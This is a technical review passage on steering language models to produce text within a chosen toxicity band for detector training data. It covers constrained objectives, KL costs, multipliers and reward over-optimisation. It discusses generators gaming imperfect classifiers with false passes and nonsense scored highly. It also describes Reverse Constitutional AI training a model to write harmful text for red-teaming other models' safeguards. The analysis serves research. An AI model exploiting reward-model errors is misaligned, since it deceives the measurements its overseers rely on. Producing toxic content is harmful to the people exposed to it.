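*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) puts all three requirements into one framework. It describes the desired output by the average values of chosen features of the text. A feature can be a classifier's score, or it can be 1 for texts with some property and 0 for the rest. If a yes-or-no feature must average 1, every text must have the property, which the paper calls a pointwise constraint. If the average must be 0.5, half of the texts must have it, which is a distributional constraint.

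Many generators could satisfy such constraints, so Khalifa and colleagues choose the one closest to the reference model *p*₀:

$$p^* = \arg\min_{p \in C} \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0)$$

Here *C* is the set of text distributions that satisfy the constraints. If all constraints are pointwise, the solution is the reference model with its failing texts removed, which is the distribution that rejection sampling draws from. With distributional constraints, the solution multiplies each text's probability by exp(η₁φ₁ + η₂φ₂ + …), where the φ's are the text's features.

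The η's can be found before any training. The program draws a large number of texts from the reference model, weights each by its exponential factor, and adjusts the η's until the weighted averages match the targets. But this only says how much likelier one text should be than another. It doesn't produce a model that can write such texts, so a generator has to learn to approximate the target:

1. A proposal model, at first the reference model itself, writes a batch of texts.
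2. Each text gets a weight, its target probability (up to a constant) divided by its probability under the proposal model.
3. An update makes the generator more likely to write each text, in proportion to its weight.
4. If the generator has come closer to the target than the proposal model is, it becomes the new proposal model.

For a toxicity band, the weights start at 1 for texts in the band and 0 for the rest, so the model begins training by imitating the texts that rejection sampling keeps. Replacing the proposal model with a better one matters when texts in the band are rare, because the better model generates more of them. Khalifa and colleagues tested this with words that appeared in about one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 of GPT-2's texts, and found that replacing the proposal model helped more when the word was rarer.

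The division in step 2 is the main difference from ordinary reward maximisation. A text's weight falls once the proposal model generates it more often than the target requires, however well the text satisfies the constraint.

None of the experiments concerned toxicity, and all used GPT-2. One pointwise constraint required positive sentiment in every text. A classifier judged 56% of 500 continuations of short openings to be positive. For CTRL, a competing model, the figure was 28% or 78%, depending on sampling settings. A distributional constraint required half the texts from a model trained on Wikipedia biographies to be about women. The share about women rose from 7.4% to 36.7% according to the results table, or 35.6% according to the text. A third experiment combined the two kinds of constraint, requiring every biography to be about sport and half to be about women. The share about sport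 rose from 17.5% to 92.9%, and the share about women from 7.4% to 31.9%.

The generator clearly moved in the right direction each time but never fully met the constraint. Part of the shortfall for women may come from how Khalifa and colleagues found the η's. They stopped adjusting once the squared error was below 0.01, which for a single constraint allows an error of ten percentage points, so the effective training target may have been only about 40%.

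A toxicity project could use score ranges as the features and set a target share for each, such as 50% of texts between 0.3 and 0.5, 35% between 0.5 and 0.7, and 15% above 0.7. It should then measure the shares in the finished output, since training may fall short of the targets.

### What a guaranteed pass costs

The divergence needed for a given pass rate has a simple lower limit. Let *q* be the reference model's pass rate and *P* the trained generator's. The divergence between the two models splits into a part for the pass rate and a part for what happens within each group:

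$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|p_0) = P\ln\frac{P}{q} + (1-P)\ln\frac{1-P}{1-q} + P\,D_{\text{pass}} + (1-P)\,D_{\text{fail}}$$

*D*_pass measures how far the generator has changed the relative probabilities of the passing texts, and *D*_fail does the same for the failing ones. Neither can be negative, so the first two terms are the least that a pass rate of *P* can cost. For a guaranteed pass, *P* is 1 and the cost is

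$$\mathrm{KL}_{\min} = -\ln q$$

If *q* is 0.2, this comes to ln 5, or 1.61 nats, because each passing text becomes exactly five times as likely as before. A pass rate of 90% requires at least 1.15 nats, so the last ten percentage points account for more than a quarter of the total. In the three-score example, moving the mean to 0.5 takes only 0.32 nats but raises the pass rate to just 27%. Using the same 0.32 nats to raise the pass rate directly would have brought it to about 56%.

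Guaranteeing a pass on every prompt requires more KL divergence from the original model when pass rates differ between prompts. If half the prompts have a pass rate of 36% and half 4% (invented figures), the average is still 20%, but the guarantee requires an average of 2.12 nats. The number of drafts needed for rejection sampling rises more sharply. At a pass rate of *q*, it needs an average of 1/*q* drafts per kept text, which is five if every prompt passes 20% of the time. With the unequal pass rates, it needs about 14 if the project wants the same number of texts from each prompt.

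A mostly polite model has to diverge somewhat from its original distribution to write toxic text, and this divergence is not necessarily harmful. The minimum divergence needed for a given pass rate leaves the passing texts in their original proportions. Divergence well above the minimum is a warning that training has changed something besides the pass rate.

### When rejection sampling beats training

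Rejection sampling reaches that minimum exactly, which no trained generator can be relied on to do. Its only cost is the discarded drafts.

Whether training is cheaper depends on how many texts the project needs. Suppose training uses *T* texts and raises the pass rate from *q* to *P*, and the project still filters the output afterwards. Training saves drafts only if the number of kept texts exceeds

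$$N = \frac{T}{1/q - 1/P}$$

With two million training texts, as in the OpenAI experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, and a final pass rate of 90%, the break-even point is about 514,000 kept texts if the reference model passes 20% of the time, about 20,000 if it passes 1% of the time, and about 2,000 if it passes 0.1% of the time. The real break-even points are higher because the formula counts only drafts, and training also has to update the model.

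AugmenToxic probably did not reach this point on the Jigsaw data. If each PPO step used 1,024 texts, as assumed earlier, training would have been worthwhile only beyond about 143,000 accepted paraphrases, and the researchers kept 122,951.

Rejection sampling is also better when a project needs several bands, because it can sort one pool of scored drafts into all of them. The pool remains useful if the threshold changes later. Training makes more sense when passing texts are very rare, the dataset is large, or some prompts hardly ever yield a passing text. It may also be necessary in a live simulation if generating dozens of drafts would take too long.

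*Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* shows how the prompt affects the toxicity of generated text. The experiment steered a small Llama model towards toxic text, either by picking the most toxic of a fixed number of drafts or by adjusting the choice of each word. Picking drafts produced at least one toxic text in ten outputs for 88% of toxic prompts but only 37% of nontoxic ones. Adjusting each word raised these figures to 99.5% and 88% but made the text less natural, with an overall perplexity of 23.87 compared with 13.97 for picking drafts. Picking from a fixed number of drafts differs from rejection sampling, which keeps drawing until a text passes.

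A compromise is to use rejection sampling to collect texts that meet the requirement, then fine-tune the model on them. Khalifa and colleagues tried this with the requirement that a text contain the word "amazing". They drew a million texts from GPT-2, which took about 48 hours, and found 4,600 with the word. When the fine-tuned model best predicted held-out examples, only 56% of its texts contained the word. Further training raised the share, but by then the model was memorising its examples. So a model fine-tuned only on passing texts still needs a filter on its output.

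### How fast acceptance falls

*Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Kim, Nam and Lee, 2025) measures how the acceptance rate changes as the target becomes more toxic. The base model has 33 million parameters and writes simple children's stories, which all began with the same words in this test. A toxicity classifier scored each draft, and the sampler accepted it with a probability equal to its score raised to a power. With a power of 0, the sampler accepts every draft. With a power of 10, it accepts a draft scoring 0.9 about 35% of the time and one scoring 0.5 about once in a thousand times.

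| Power | Accepted drafts | Drafts per accepted text | Mean toxicity | Similarity between texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 0.010 | 0.456 |
| 1 | 0.99% | about 100 | 0.378 | 0.405 |
| 10 | 0.06% | about 1,700 | 0.913 | 0.398 |

The number of drafts per accepted text is calculated from the published acceptance rates. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between numerical representations of the texts' meaning, so a lower figure means more variety. The accepted texts were slightly more varied than the model's ordinary output, which suggests that a high toxicity score does not by itself make texts alike. The base model is an extreme case, though, because it was built to write stories for children and very rarely writes toxic ones. A model already fine-tuned on toxic comments would have a much higher acceptance rate. The experiment also used a gradual preference for higher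 scores, so it doesn't show how a band would affect the acceptance rate or variety.

To avoid drawing 1,700 drafts, Kim and colleagues generated many partial stories in parallel. A small network predicted which were likely to become toxic, and the sampler copied those and dropped the rest. They then fine-tuned the base model on the resulting stories and repeated the process. Over successive rounds, the stories approached the toxicity and variety of the rejection samples. They did better on the two measures combined than stories from models trained with DPO or GRPO, two common methods for training directly on preferences or rewards.

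Their measure of how well the sampler matched the target, the divergence of the target from the sampler's word-by-word proposals, is less encouraging. It fell from 7.97 to 7.02 over two rounds, but an acceptance rate of 0.06% and a mean toxicity of 0.913 imply that the unmodified model was already within about 6.6 nats of the same target. If the two figures are comparable, the network's proposals alone were no closer to the target than the original model, and much of the sampler's match to the target came from the copying and dropping.

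### Multipliers that adjust the reward

The methods so far either fix the reward in advance or leave the model alone. Constrained reinforcement learning instead adjusts the reward during training. The project chooses something to maximise, such as text quality *R*(*y*), and sets limits on the mean toxicity score, a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*. Each limit has a multiplier, a weight that is never negative. The generator then receives the reward

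$$r(y) = R(y) + (\mu_l - \mu_u)\,s(y)$$

where *s*(*y*) is the text's toxicity score, and the usual KL penalty applies as well. After each batch, with mean score *s̄*, the multipliers change by

$$\mu_l \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \mu_l + \alpha(l - \bar{s})\bigr), \qquad \mu_u \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \mu_u + \alpha(\bar{s} - u)\bigr)$$

The step size α sets how fast the multipliers μ_l and μ_u change. With limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and an invented α of 0.5, a batch with an average toxicity of 0.26 raises μ_l by 0.07, which increases the reward for toxicity. A batch averaging 0.7 raises μ_u by 0.05, which reduces that reward. When the average is between the limits, both multipliers shrink towards zero.

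Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used multipliers to stop training from raising a reward beyond the point where it is useful. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations with two rewards, one for similarity to the human reply and one for matching its intent. For each reward, they found the value beyond which other automatic measures of quality fell, and used it as the limit. The limits therefore did not come from human judgements of quality.

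Two of their variants make staying close to the reference model the main aim. One requires each reward to reach at least its limit. The multiplier on a reward drops to zero once the limit is met, so the reward can still drift higher as the model is trained toward other aims. The other variant requires each reward to equal its limit, and the multiplier can turn negative and push the reward back down. Holding mean toxicity at exactly 0.5 would require the second variant.

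If the constraint is a band on the mean and the only other aim is to stay close to the reference model, training ideally stops at the nearest edge of the band, which is 0.4 in the three-score example. About 49% of texts would then score 0.1, 26% would score 0.5 and 24% would score 0.9. The mean satisfies the constraint, but almost three quarters of the texts lie outside the band.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used Lagrange multipliers to train a chatbot. Two models trained on human comparisons scored each answer, one for helpfulness and the other for harm. Comparisons alone would not have given the harm score a meaningful zero, so crowdworkers also labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and training pushed the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. A toxicity score learned from comparisons can be given a threshold in the same way. Using the raw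 output of a safety classifier as the harm score reduced harm considerably less.

Their multiplier λ follows a slightly different rule:

$$\ln\lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln\lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,(\bar{c} + d)$$

Here *c̄* is a moving average of the harm score and −*d* is the limit on it. Updating the logarithm keeps λ positive. The moving average prevents a single unusual batch from changing the reward too much.

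Over three rounds of training, the share of answers that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, while human raters also found the answers more helpful. The constraint does not account for all of this improvement, because each round added new human judgements, and the later rounds added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Dai and colleagues tested the multiplier separately by comparing it with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. GPT-4 judged that none matched it on helpfulness and harmlessness together. But in theory, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value should lead to the same ideal generator. They tested nothing between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5, so a better fixed weight may exist. The practical advantage of a multiplier is that it avoids a search for the right weight.

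Multipliers react slowly. If α is 0.05, the lower limit is 0.4 and the mean stays at 0.26 for 100 batches, μ_l climbs to 0.7. If the mean then rises to 0.45, the multiplier falls by only 0.0025 per batch and would take 280 batches to return to zero. Until then it keeps pushing toxicity up, perhaps beyond the upper limit. A training run as short as AugmenToxic's twenty steps would end before the multipliers settled.

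*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proved that some constrained problems cannot be solved by any fixed weighting of the rewards, and that ordinary multiplier methods can fail on them too. For example, suppose a model can write only texts scoring 0.1 or 0.9 for toxicity and must average 0.5. Any positive weight on toxicity makes 0.9 the best choice every time, and any negative weight makes it 0.1, so training can swing between the two. A KL penalty removes this difficulty because it rewards keeping both kinds of text. The paper's method instead gives the policy the current multipliers as input, so that it can change its behaviour as they change.

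### Putting the constraint on the pass rate

A limit on the average toxicity score still allows individual texts to exceed it. If the average is 0.5, up to 55% of texts could score 0.9. Dai and colleagues first wrote their constraint for each answer separately, then replaced it with a constraint on the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every possible answer complies. In the second and third rounds, they tightened the limit on the average harm score from 0 to −3, which leaves a margin but doesn't guarantee the score of any single answer.

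A better reply is to constrain the pass rate. This needs no new method, because a pass rate is also an average. Each text scores 1 if it lies in the band and 0 if it doesn't, and the multiplier rises whenever the batch's pass rate *P̂* is below the target *P*\*:

$$\mu \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \mu + \alpha(P^* - \hat{P})\bigr)$$

The generator receives a reward of μ for a text in the band and nothing otherwise. This is the step reward applied at both ends of the band, except that training finds the size of the step. If the only other term is a KL penalty with weight β, raising the pass rate from 20% to 90% requires μ = 3.6β in the ideal case, and raising it to 99% requires 6.0β. If the target is 100%, μ never stops growing. It is therefore sensible to train for about 90% and use a filter to discard the texts outside the band, since the filter can guarantee each remaining text's score and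 training can't.

Like any step reward, a constraint on the pass rate gives no signal when almost no texts pass. The project could therefore start with a constraint on the mean and switch to one on the pass rate once a reasonable share of texts falls within the band. If overly toxic texts do more harm, the project can also limit the two kinds of failure separately, for example by allowing at most 8% of texts below the band and 2% above it.

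An overall pass rate can still hide bad results for some prompts. If 80% of prompts always produce a passing text and the other 20% do so half the time, the overall rate is 90%. Using separate multipliers for neutral and hostile prompts would show the difference between the two groups and penalize toxicity more heavily in the group that fails more often.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), a recent successor to Safe RLHF, strengthens the promise. It trains against a deliberately pessimistic limit, then tests the finished model on data kept out of training. The procedure returns the model only if an upper confidence bound on its average harm is low enough. The same check would work for a pass rate. If 930 of 1,000 new texts lie in the band, the true rate is above 91% with about 95% confidence, so a project could claim a rate of at least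 90%, but not 93%.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor, RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of harm scores instead of the average. It requires a form of dominance, which usually means that at every level of harm, the share of answers above that level must be no larger than in a comparison distribution. Many harmless answers then could not offset a few very harmful ones. The condition would need changing for a toxicity band, because dominance only pushes scores in one direction. The paper's own method trades off reward against harm as the model generates text, without changing the model's weights.

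*JudgePanel* (2026) offers another alternative to fixed weights, which stay the same however close a reward is to its target. It uses several rewards at once to train a model to judge other models' answers. At regular intervals, it adjusts each reward's weight according to how far that reward is from its target, so the weight shrinks as the gap closes. These adaptive weights did better than fixed ones in its experiments. The same rule could hold a toxicity pass rate near its target, but it lacks the theory that links multipliers to a constraint, so the project would have to check the final rate more carefully.

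## How optimisation lowers the quality of the text

A generator can reach its target pass rate while its texts get worse. The goal is readable text that people would judge toxic to the chosen degree, but the reward only approximates this, and training reinforces whatever raises it. Over-optimisation means continuing to raise the reward after the text has stopped improving by that standard. The scores still rise, but readers find more text that is repetitive, incoherent or not toxic at all.

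### Where the true reward peaks

Measuring over-optimisation requires rating the true quality of the text at many stages of training, which is expensive to do with human raters. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with six billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They had it label which text was better in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models to predict its choices from up to 90,000 of these labels. They then trained a GPT-3 model to raise a smaller model's score, without a KL penalty. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell.

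The curve that fitted best for reinforcement learning was

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta' \ln d)$$

where *R* is the gain in gold reward since the start of training and *d* is the square root of the generator's KL divergence from the model it started as. The constants α and β′ come from fitting the curve to the measurements, and β′ has nothing to do with β, the weight of the KL penalty. At the peak, the slope is zero:

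$$\frac{dR}{dd} = \alpha - \beta' \ln d - \beta' = 0, \qquad \ln d^* = \frac{\alpha}{\beta'} - 1$$

If we invent values of 1 for α and 0.4 for β′, ln *d*\* is 1.5, so the peak is at *d* ≈ 4.5, a divergence of about 20 nats.

Substituting *d*\* into the curve shows that, for any α and β′, the gold reward is *x*(1 − ln *x*) times its peak value, where *x* is the distance travelled as a fraction of the distance to the peak.

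| KL divergence, compared with the peak | Gold reward, as a share of the peak |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% |
| Half | 95% |
| Equal | 100% |
| Double | 92% |
| Four times | 61% |
| 7.4 times | 0% |

Stopping too early does less harm than overshooting by the same factor, so a project that doesn't know where its peak lies should stop early. The formula fails close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. They also fitted it to reward models learned from comparisons, so we can't infer anything about a toxicity classifier such as Perspective from their constants.

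Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the generator moving away from the kind of text the reward model was trained on. A reward model may learn that longer answers are better, which is true up to a point, and then give absurdly long ones high scores. A toxicity classifier could fail in the same way. Its training data probably contains few comments that repeat one swear word fifty times, so it may not have learned to score them low. Random errors in the reward would not explain the fall. If the measured reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the true reward still rises with the measured reward, but more slowly. For example, if the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true reward, 80% of each measured gain is real.

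In these experiments, the gold reward peaked later and higher with larger reward models, because β′ fell smoothly as the reward model grew while α hardly changed. A larger generator did not over-optimise more, as the versions with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

Fresh labels should also help. If a project splits the same distance into *k* stages and trains a new reward model on new judgements before each one, the formula predicts an extra gold reward of β′*d* ln *k*. At the original peak, two stages would add 69% to the gain. This assumes that α and β′ stay the same at every stage and that distances add up, and Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction. It is still a good reason to have people rate the generator's texts partway through training.

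### More data allows only a little more optimisation

Some newer methods train the generator directly on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, with no separate reward model, but they also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits their results when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold reward. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. The models also learned to write longer answers. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between quality and divergence but did not stop over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

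The amount of human judgement behind a reward limits how far training can usefully go. Gao and colleagues saw that more data helped, but found no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. They treat the true rewards of possible texts as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If *M* is the number of comparisons, *K* the divergence allowed in nats, and *p* the share of possible texts that suit a given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

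$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, further divergence no longer raises this limit, but it can still do harm. With the 5,000 comparisons that Ziegler and colleagues found sufficient for simple style tasks, the limit stops rising when *K* reaches 9.2 nats, even if we generously assume that every text suits every prompt. A hundred times as many comparisons would raise that point only to 13.8 nats.

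A project that wants rare texts could reach this limit. If one reference text in 1,000 passes, guaranteeing a pass takes at least 6.9 nats, three quarters of the 9.2. The formula gives only an upper limit. Aouad and colleagues prove that gains of this order are possible, but their construction runs out of information at about 4.6 nats, half of the 9.2.

Their experiments give stronger support for the slow growth than for the exact formula. A reward model with 70 billion parameters replaced the human labellers, and smaller models learned from between 600 and 300,000 of its choices. For the smallest of these models, without noise in the labels, a straight line in √(ln *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 99.0% for a line in ln *M* and 57% for a line in *M*. Adding noise that flipped a third of the labels lowered the best fits to around 95%.

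The tests selected or reweighted ready-made answers and did not train a generator. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than picking the best of several drafts, both while quality improves and while it later declines. If the formula is used as a stopping rule, a KL budget taken from these experiments would therefore probably stop PPO too soon, which is less harmful than stopping too late.

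### When the KL penalty does not protect

The KL penalty is the standard protection against over-optimisation, but in the experiments by Gao and colleagues it worked no better than stopping early. The gold reward depended only on how far the generator had moved from its starting point. At the same distance, the penalty raised the measured reward but not the gold reward, so the measured reward overstated the quality of the text by more. The researchers warn that other training settings could change this result.

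The penalty can fail completely when a reward model's errors have no upper limit. Imagine a piece of nonsense that the reference model writes once in a million texts and that the reward model scores at 1,000 by mistake, when ordinary texts score between 0 and 1. If the generator writes it 1% of the time, the average reward rises by 10. The divergence is

$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.000001} + 0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.999999} \approx 0.08 \text{ nats}$$

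With β at 1, the deduction is 0.08, far too small to discourage the nonsense. KL divergence measures how much the probabilities change, regardless of how bad the newly likely texts are.

A toxicity score can't exceed 1, so the same piece of nonsense would add at most 0.01 to the average. This is an advantage of a classifier score over an unbounded learned reward. But a bounded score can still be wrong about many texts at once, and the penalty does little about that.

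### Texts that pass without being toxic

A false pass is a text that meets the toxicity floor even though readers would not call it toxic. It might be a harmless remark that names a minority, a comment that quotes an insult to condemn it, or a string of hostile words that makes no sense.

In an invented example, 4% of the reference model's texts pass the floor rightly and 1% pass wrongly. Perfect conditioning, which removes every failing text and changes nothing else, has this effect:

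| | Reference model | After perfect conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Passes and is toxic | 4% | 80% |
| Passes but is not toxic | 1% | 20% |
| Fails | 95% | 0% |

The pass rate is now 100%, but a fifth of the texts are mislabelled. Rejection sampling would give the same 20%, so this is not a fault in the training. Both methods make every passing text 20 times as likely as before, including the texts that pass by mistake.

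A step reward removes the incentive to go far beyond the threshold, but it cannot reduce the 20% because it rewards a false pass as much as a genuine one.

Rewarding the raw score can raise or lower the share of false passes among passing texts. If false passes score 0.95 and genuine ones 0.75, and β is 0.1, the ideal generator favours the false ones by an extra factor of e², or about 7.4, and their share rises from 20% to 65%. If the scores are reversed, the share falls to about 3%. A project should therefore check how its classifier scores false passes before choosing a reward that favours high scores or raising the floor to remove them.

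Real training can also push the share above 20% with a step reward. PPO reinforces whatever passes first, and a single phrase that fools the classifier may be easier to find and repeat than a convincing insult. The KL penalty would hardly resist. Suppose that half of the passing texts are false instead of a fifth. The extra divergence is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.8} \approx 0.22 \text{ nats}$$

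With β at 0.2, this lowers the average reward by less than 0.05, while passing instead of failing raises AugmenToxic's reward by 11. Even if every text the generator wrote were a false pass, the average reward would fall by only about 0.32.

To distinguish the classifier's ordinary errors from the damage done by training, a project can have people rate two samples of texts that pass the classifier, one drawn from the reference model by rejection sampling and one from the trained generator. If 20% of the first sample and 45% of the second are false passes, training has raised the rate of false passes. If the rate is 20% in both, the project needs a better classifier, and changing the training won't help.

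A second classifier can remove some of the false passes. As an invented example, suppose that 80 of every 100 texts that pass the first classifier are genuine passes and 20 are false. If the second classifier accepts 90% of the genuine passes and 30% of the false ones, 72 genuine and 6 false passes remain, and the false share falls from 20% to under 8%. This works only if the two classifiers make different mistakes, which is doubtful when both learned from similar labels. The second classifier must also be excluded from the reward, or the generator will learn to exploit the errors of both.

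### Did AugmenToxic's generator learn to copy?

Quality measures, like rewards, can be misleading. In AugmenToxic, the word overlap with human paraphrases (ROUGE-1) nearly doubled during PPO, although it was not part of the reward. The other quality measures that Bodaghi and colleagues report also rose: ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of neighbouring words; METEOR, which also credits synonyms and related word forms; and BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words in context.

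| Measure | Fine-tuning alone | PPO with Perspective | PPO with HateRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.416 | 0.798 | 0.788 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.392 | 0.793 | 0.784 |
| METEOR | 0.526 | 0.831 | 0.803 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.539 | 0.920 | 0.892 |

The authors interpret these figures as "noticeable improvements in paraphrasing quality" caused by PPO. A more likely explanation is that the generator changed less of its input. This is an inference, because the published tables compare the outputs only with human paraphrases, not with the original sentences.

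The test data favours models that copy their input. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, used word swapping and back-translation to make the sentences in each pair overlap. *Towards Structure-aware Paraphrase Identification with Phrase Alignment Using Sentence Encoders* (2022) confirms that PAWS pairs generally overlap more than those in other paraphrase datasets. If a model returned each PAWS sentence unchanged, its output would therefore share most of its words with the human paraphrase. *Unsupervised Paraphrasing without Translation* (2019) points out that overlap measures do not penalise copying.

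Mao and Lee (2019), in *Polly Want a Cracker*, scored the original sentences from three datasets as if they were paraphrases. On a Twitter dataset, copying scored 65.3 on BLEU, another overlap measure, compared with 45.7 for the best published model. Copying still scored higher when they cut off more than a third of each tweet. On Quora questions, it beat the best model on METEOR but not on BLEU. It did badly on image captions, where two descriptions of the same picture often use different words. So copying scores well where the paired sentences overlap, as they do in PAWS.

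Copying the prompt would also earn AugmenToxic's toxicity reward whenever the prompt was toxic enough. Overlap rose by almost the same amount with both reward classifiers, which suggests that the rise has little to do with how either one scores toxicity.

Some details don't fit the copying explanation, though. According to the article, the prompts during PPO were neutral PAWS sentences, and copying those would have earned a reward of −10 nearly every time. The reward favours copying only if the prompts actually used included toxic comments. Plain copying also wouldn't make ROUGE-2 almost equal to ROUGE-1. Swapping two non-adjacent words in a 20-word sentence leaves every word matched, so ROUGE-1 stays at 1, but it breaks up to four of the 19 neighbouring pairs, which could lower ROUGE-2 to about 0.8. The two measures were already close before PPO, which may mean the scoring is unusual in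 some way.

The low starting score of 0.416 is as strange as the rise, because a model fine-tuned on pairs that share most of their words should easily score higher. Output length might explain part of this. Bodaghi and colleagues set a minimum output length of 50 for the PPO stage, and if they tested the fine-tuned model with shorter outputs, those would have missed many of the reference words just by being short. Length would not readily explain why BERTScore's precision also rose, from 0.547 to 0.924, since adding words to an output doesn't make its words match the reference better.

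A test of whether the generator copies would run every model on the same PAWS test sentences with the same length settings, and measure how much each output overlaps with its input and with the human paraphrase. It would also score the unchanged inputs as if they were a model's outputs, in line with Mao and Lee's recommendation. If PPO raised the overlap with the input, and the outputs match the human paraphrases no better than the unchanged inputs do, the generator learned to copy. If they match better, the authors are right.

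A near-copy of a toxic comment meets the minimum toxicity and reads well, but a detector would learn little more from it than from seeing the original again, which requires no text generation. Bodaghi and colleagues say they made sure that the generated set did not contain the original comments. This would exclude exact copies, but not comments with one word changed.

### Clamping the reward model in Reverse Constitutional AI

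In the more recent *Reverse Constitutional AI*, Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to preserve quality by changing how the reward model learns. They trained the language model Llama3-8B to write harmful text for testing the safeguards of other models. A larger model, Llama3-70B, ranked pairs of answers by toxicity and coherence, and a reward model learned from these rankings. They then used PPO to train Llama3-8B to raise the learned reward. The method sets no floor or ceiling on toxicity, so it is relevant here mainly for how it kept the text coherent.

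Without extra protection, the generator drifted towards a few harmful themes that earned high rewards, even when they were unrelated to the prompt. Fang and colleagues countered this with "probability clamping". The reward model normally uses the Bradley–Terry formula to compute the probability *P* that the higher-ranked of two answers is better, and training minimises −log *P*. Clamping raises any *P* below 0.4 to 0.4 and lowers any *P* above 0.6 to 0.6. These limits apply to a comparison between two answers and are unrelated to a toxicity band of 0.4 to 0.6.

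The judge, again Llama3-70B, rated coherence at 2.82 out of 5 without clamping and 3.24 with it, a rise of 15%. A combined score, weighted 0.7 for toxicity and 0.3 for coherence, rose from 2.81 to 3.00. These figures imply an average toxicity rating of about 2.8 without clamping and 2.9 with it, so clamping apparently improved coherence without reducing toxicity. Among the three ranges tested, tighter limits gave better results than looser ones.

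The explanation for this improvement is less convincing. Fang and colleagues argue that the reward model can learn almost nothing more from a pair when *P* is close to 1, and that clamping keeps it learning. But an ordinary hard clamp would stop the learning, because the clamped value is constant outside the limits and the pair no longer affects training. *P* reaches 0.6 when the gap between the two rewards is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, so learning from a pair stops there. The table shows how strongly a pair pushes the reward model to widen the gap.

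| Reward of the higher-ranked answer minus that of the other | *P* | Push without a clamp | Push with a hard clamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 |

The first row is worrying because a hard clamp prevents any correction to a pair that the reward model has ranked badly wrong. Ordinary training would correct this pair more strongly than any other. A clamp that limited the loss value but still allowed the correction would avoid this problem, so anyone reusing the method would need to check which version the released code contains.

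If the clamp is hard, it may help simply because it keeps the reward gaps small, which weakens optimisation when the KL penalty is fixed. The version without clamping may have been trained past the point where its text was best. A larger β or fewer training steps might then have improved coherence just as much, and a comparison with either would show whether clamping adds anything. The printed training objective also measures KL divergence from the generator's previous version rather than from a frozen reference model. If the training followed that formula, the penalty limited each step but not the total drift, which would make the unclamped version a weak baseline.

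Label smoothing is a safer way to limit the gaps. The reward model could learn to predict that the higher-ranked answer wins 60% of the time. The push on each pair is then 0.6 − *P*, which is zero at a gap of 0.41 and negative beyond it, so larger gaps shrink. A pair with a gap of −2 still gets a push of 0.48 in the right direction.

Because Llama3-70B both ranked the training pairs and judged the results, the scores partly measure how well the generator learned to match this one model's preferences. This affects the comparison between the two versions less than their absolute scores, since both learned from the same rankings. The coherence rating is also ambiguous. The original Llama3-8B, which tends to refuse such requests, got a lower rating than either version, although a refusal is coherent, so the rating probably also reflected whether the answer followed the prompt. Fang and colleagues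 mention a small check by experts that supported the automatic scores, and they acknowledge that the judge's blind spots could have affected the data.

In their data, quality also peaked before PPO began. To produce training examples, the model criticised and rewrote its own answers four times to make them more harmful. Toxicity rose in every round, while coherence rose from 2.10 after the first round to 3.05 after the third and then fell in the fourth. Pushing for more toxicity can therefore make a text less coherent even without reinforcement learning, so a project that rewrites its drafts repeatedly should compare the rounds instead of just keeping the last one.

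### What a ceiling removes

A ceiling causes the opposite kind of error. Training removes harmless texts that the classifier scores above the limit, along with the toxic ones.

Two 2021 studies found that detoxifying language models harms some groups more than others. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, by Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, reported that even basic methods lowered automatic toxicity scores, but that the models became worse at covering text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. After strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the high scores that remained. This is expected, because false alarms make up more of the high scores once most of the toxic text is gone. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, by Xu, Pathak and colleagues, found that the quality of generated text fell most when the prompt was in African American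 English or mentioned a minority. They traced this to misleading patterns in the toxicity datasets, where text of both kinds is often labelled toxic.

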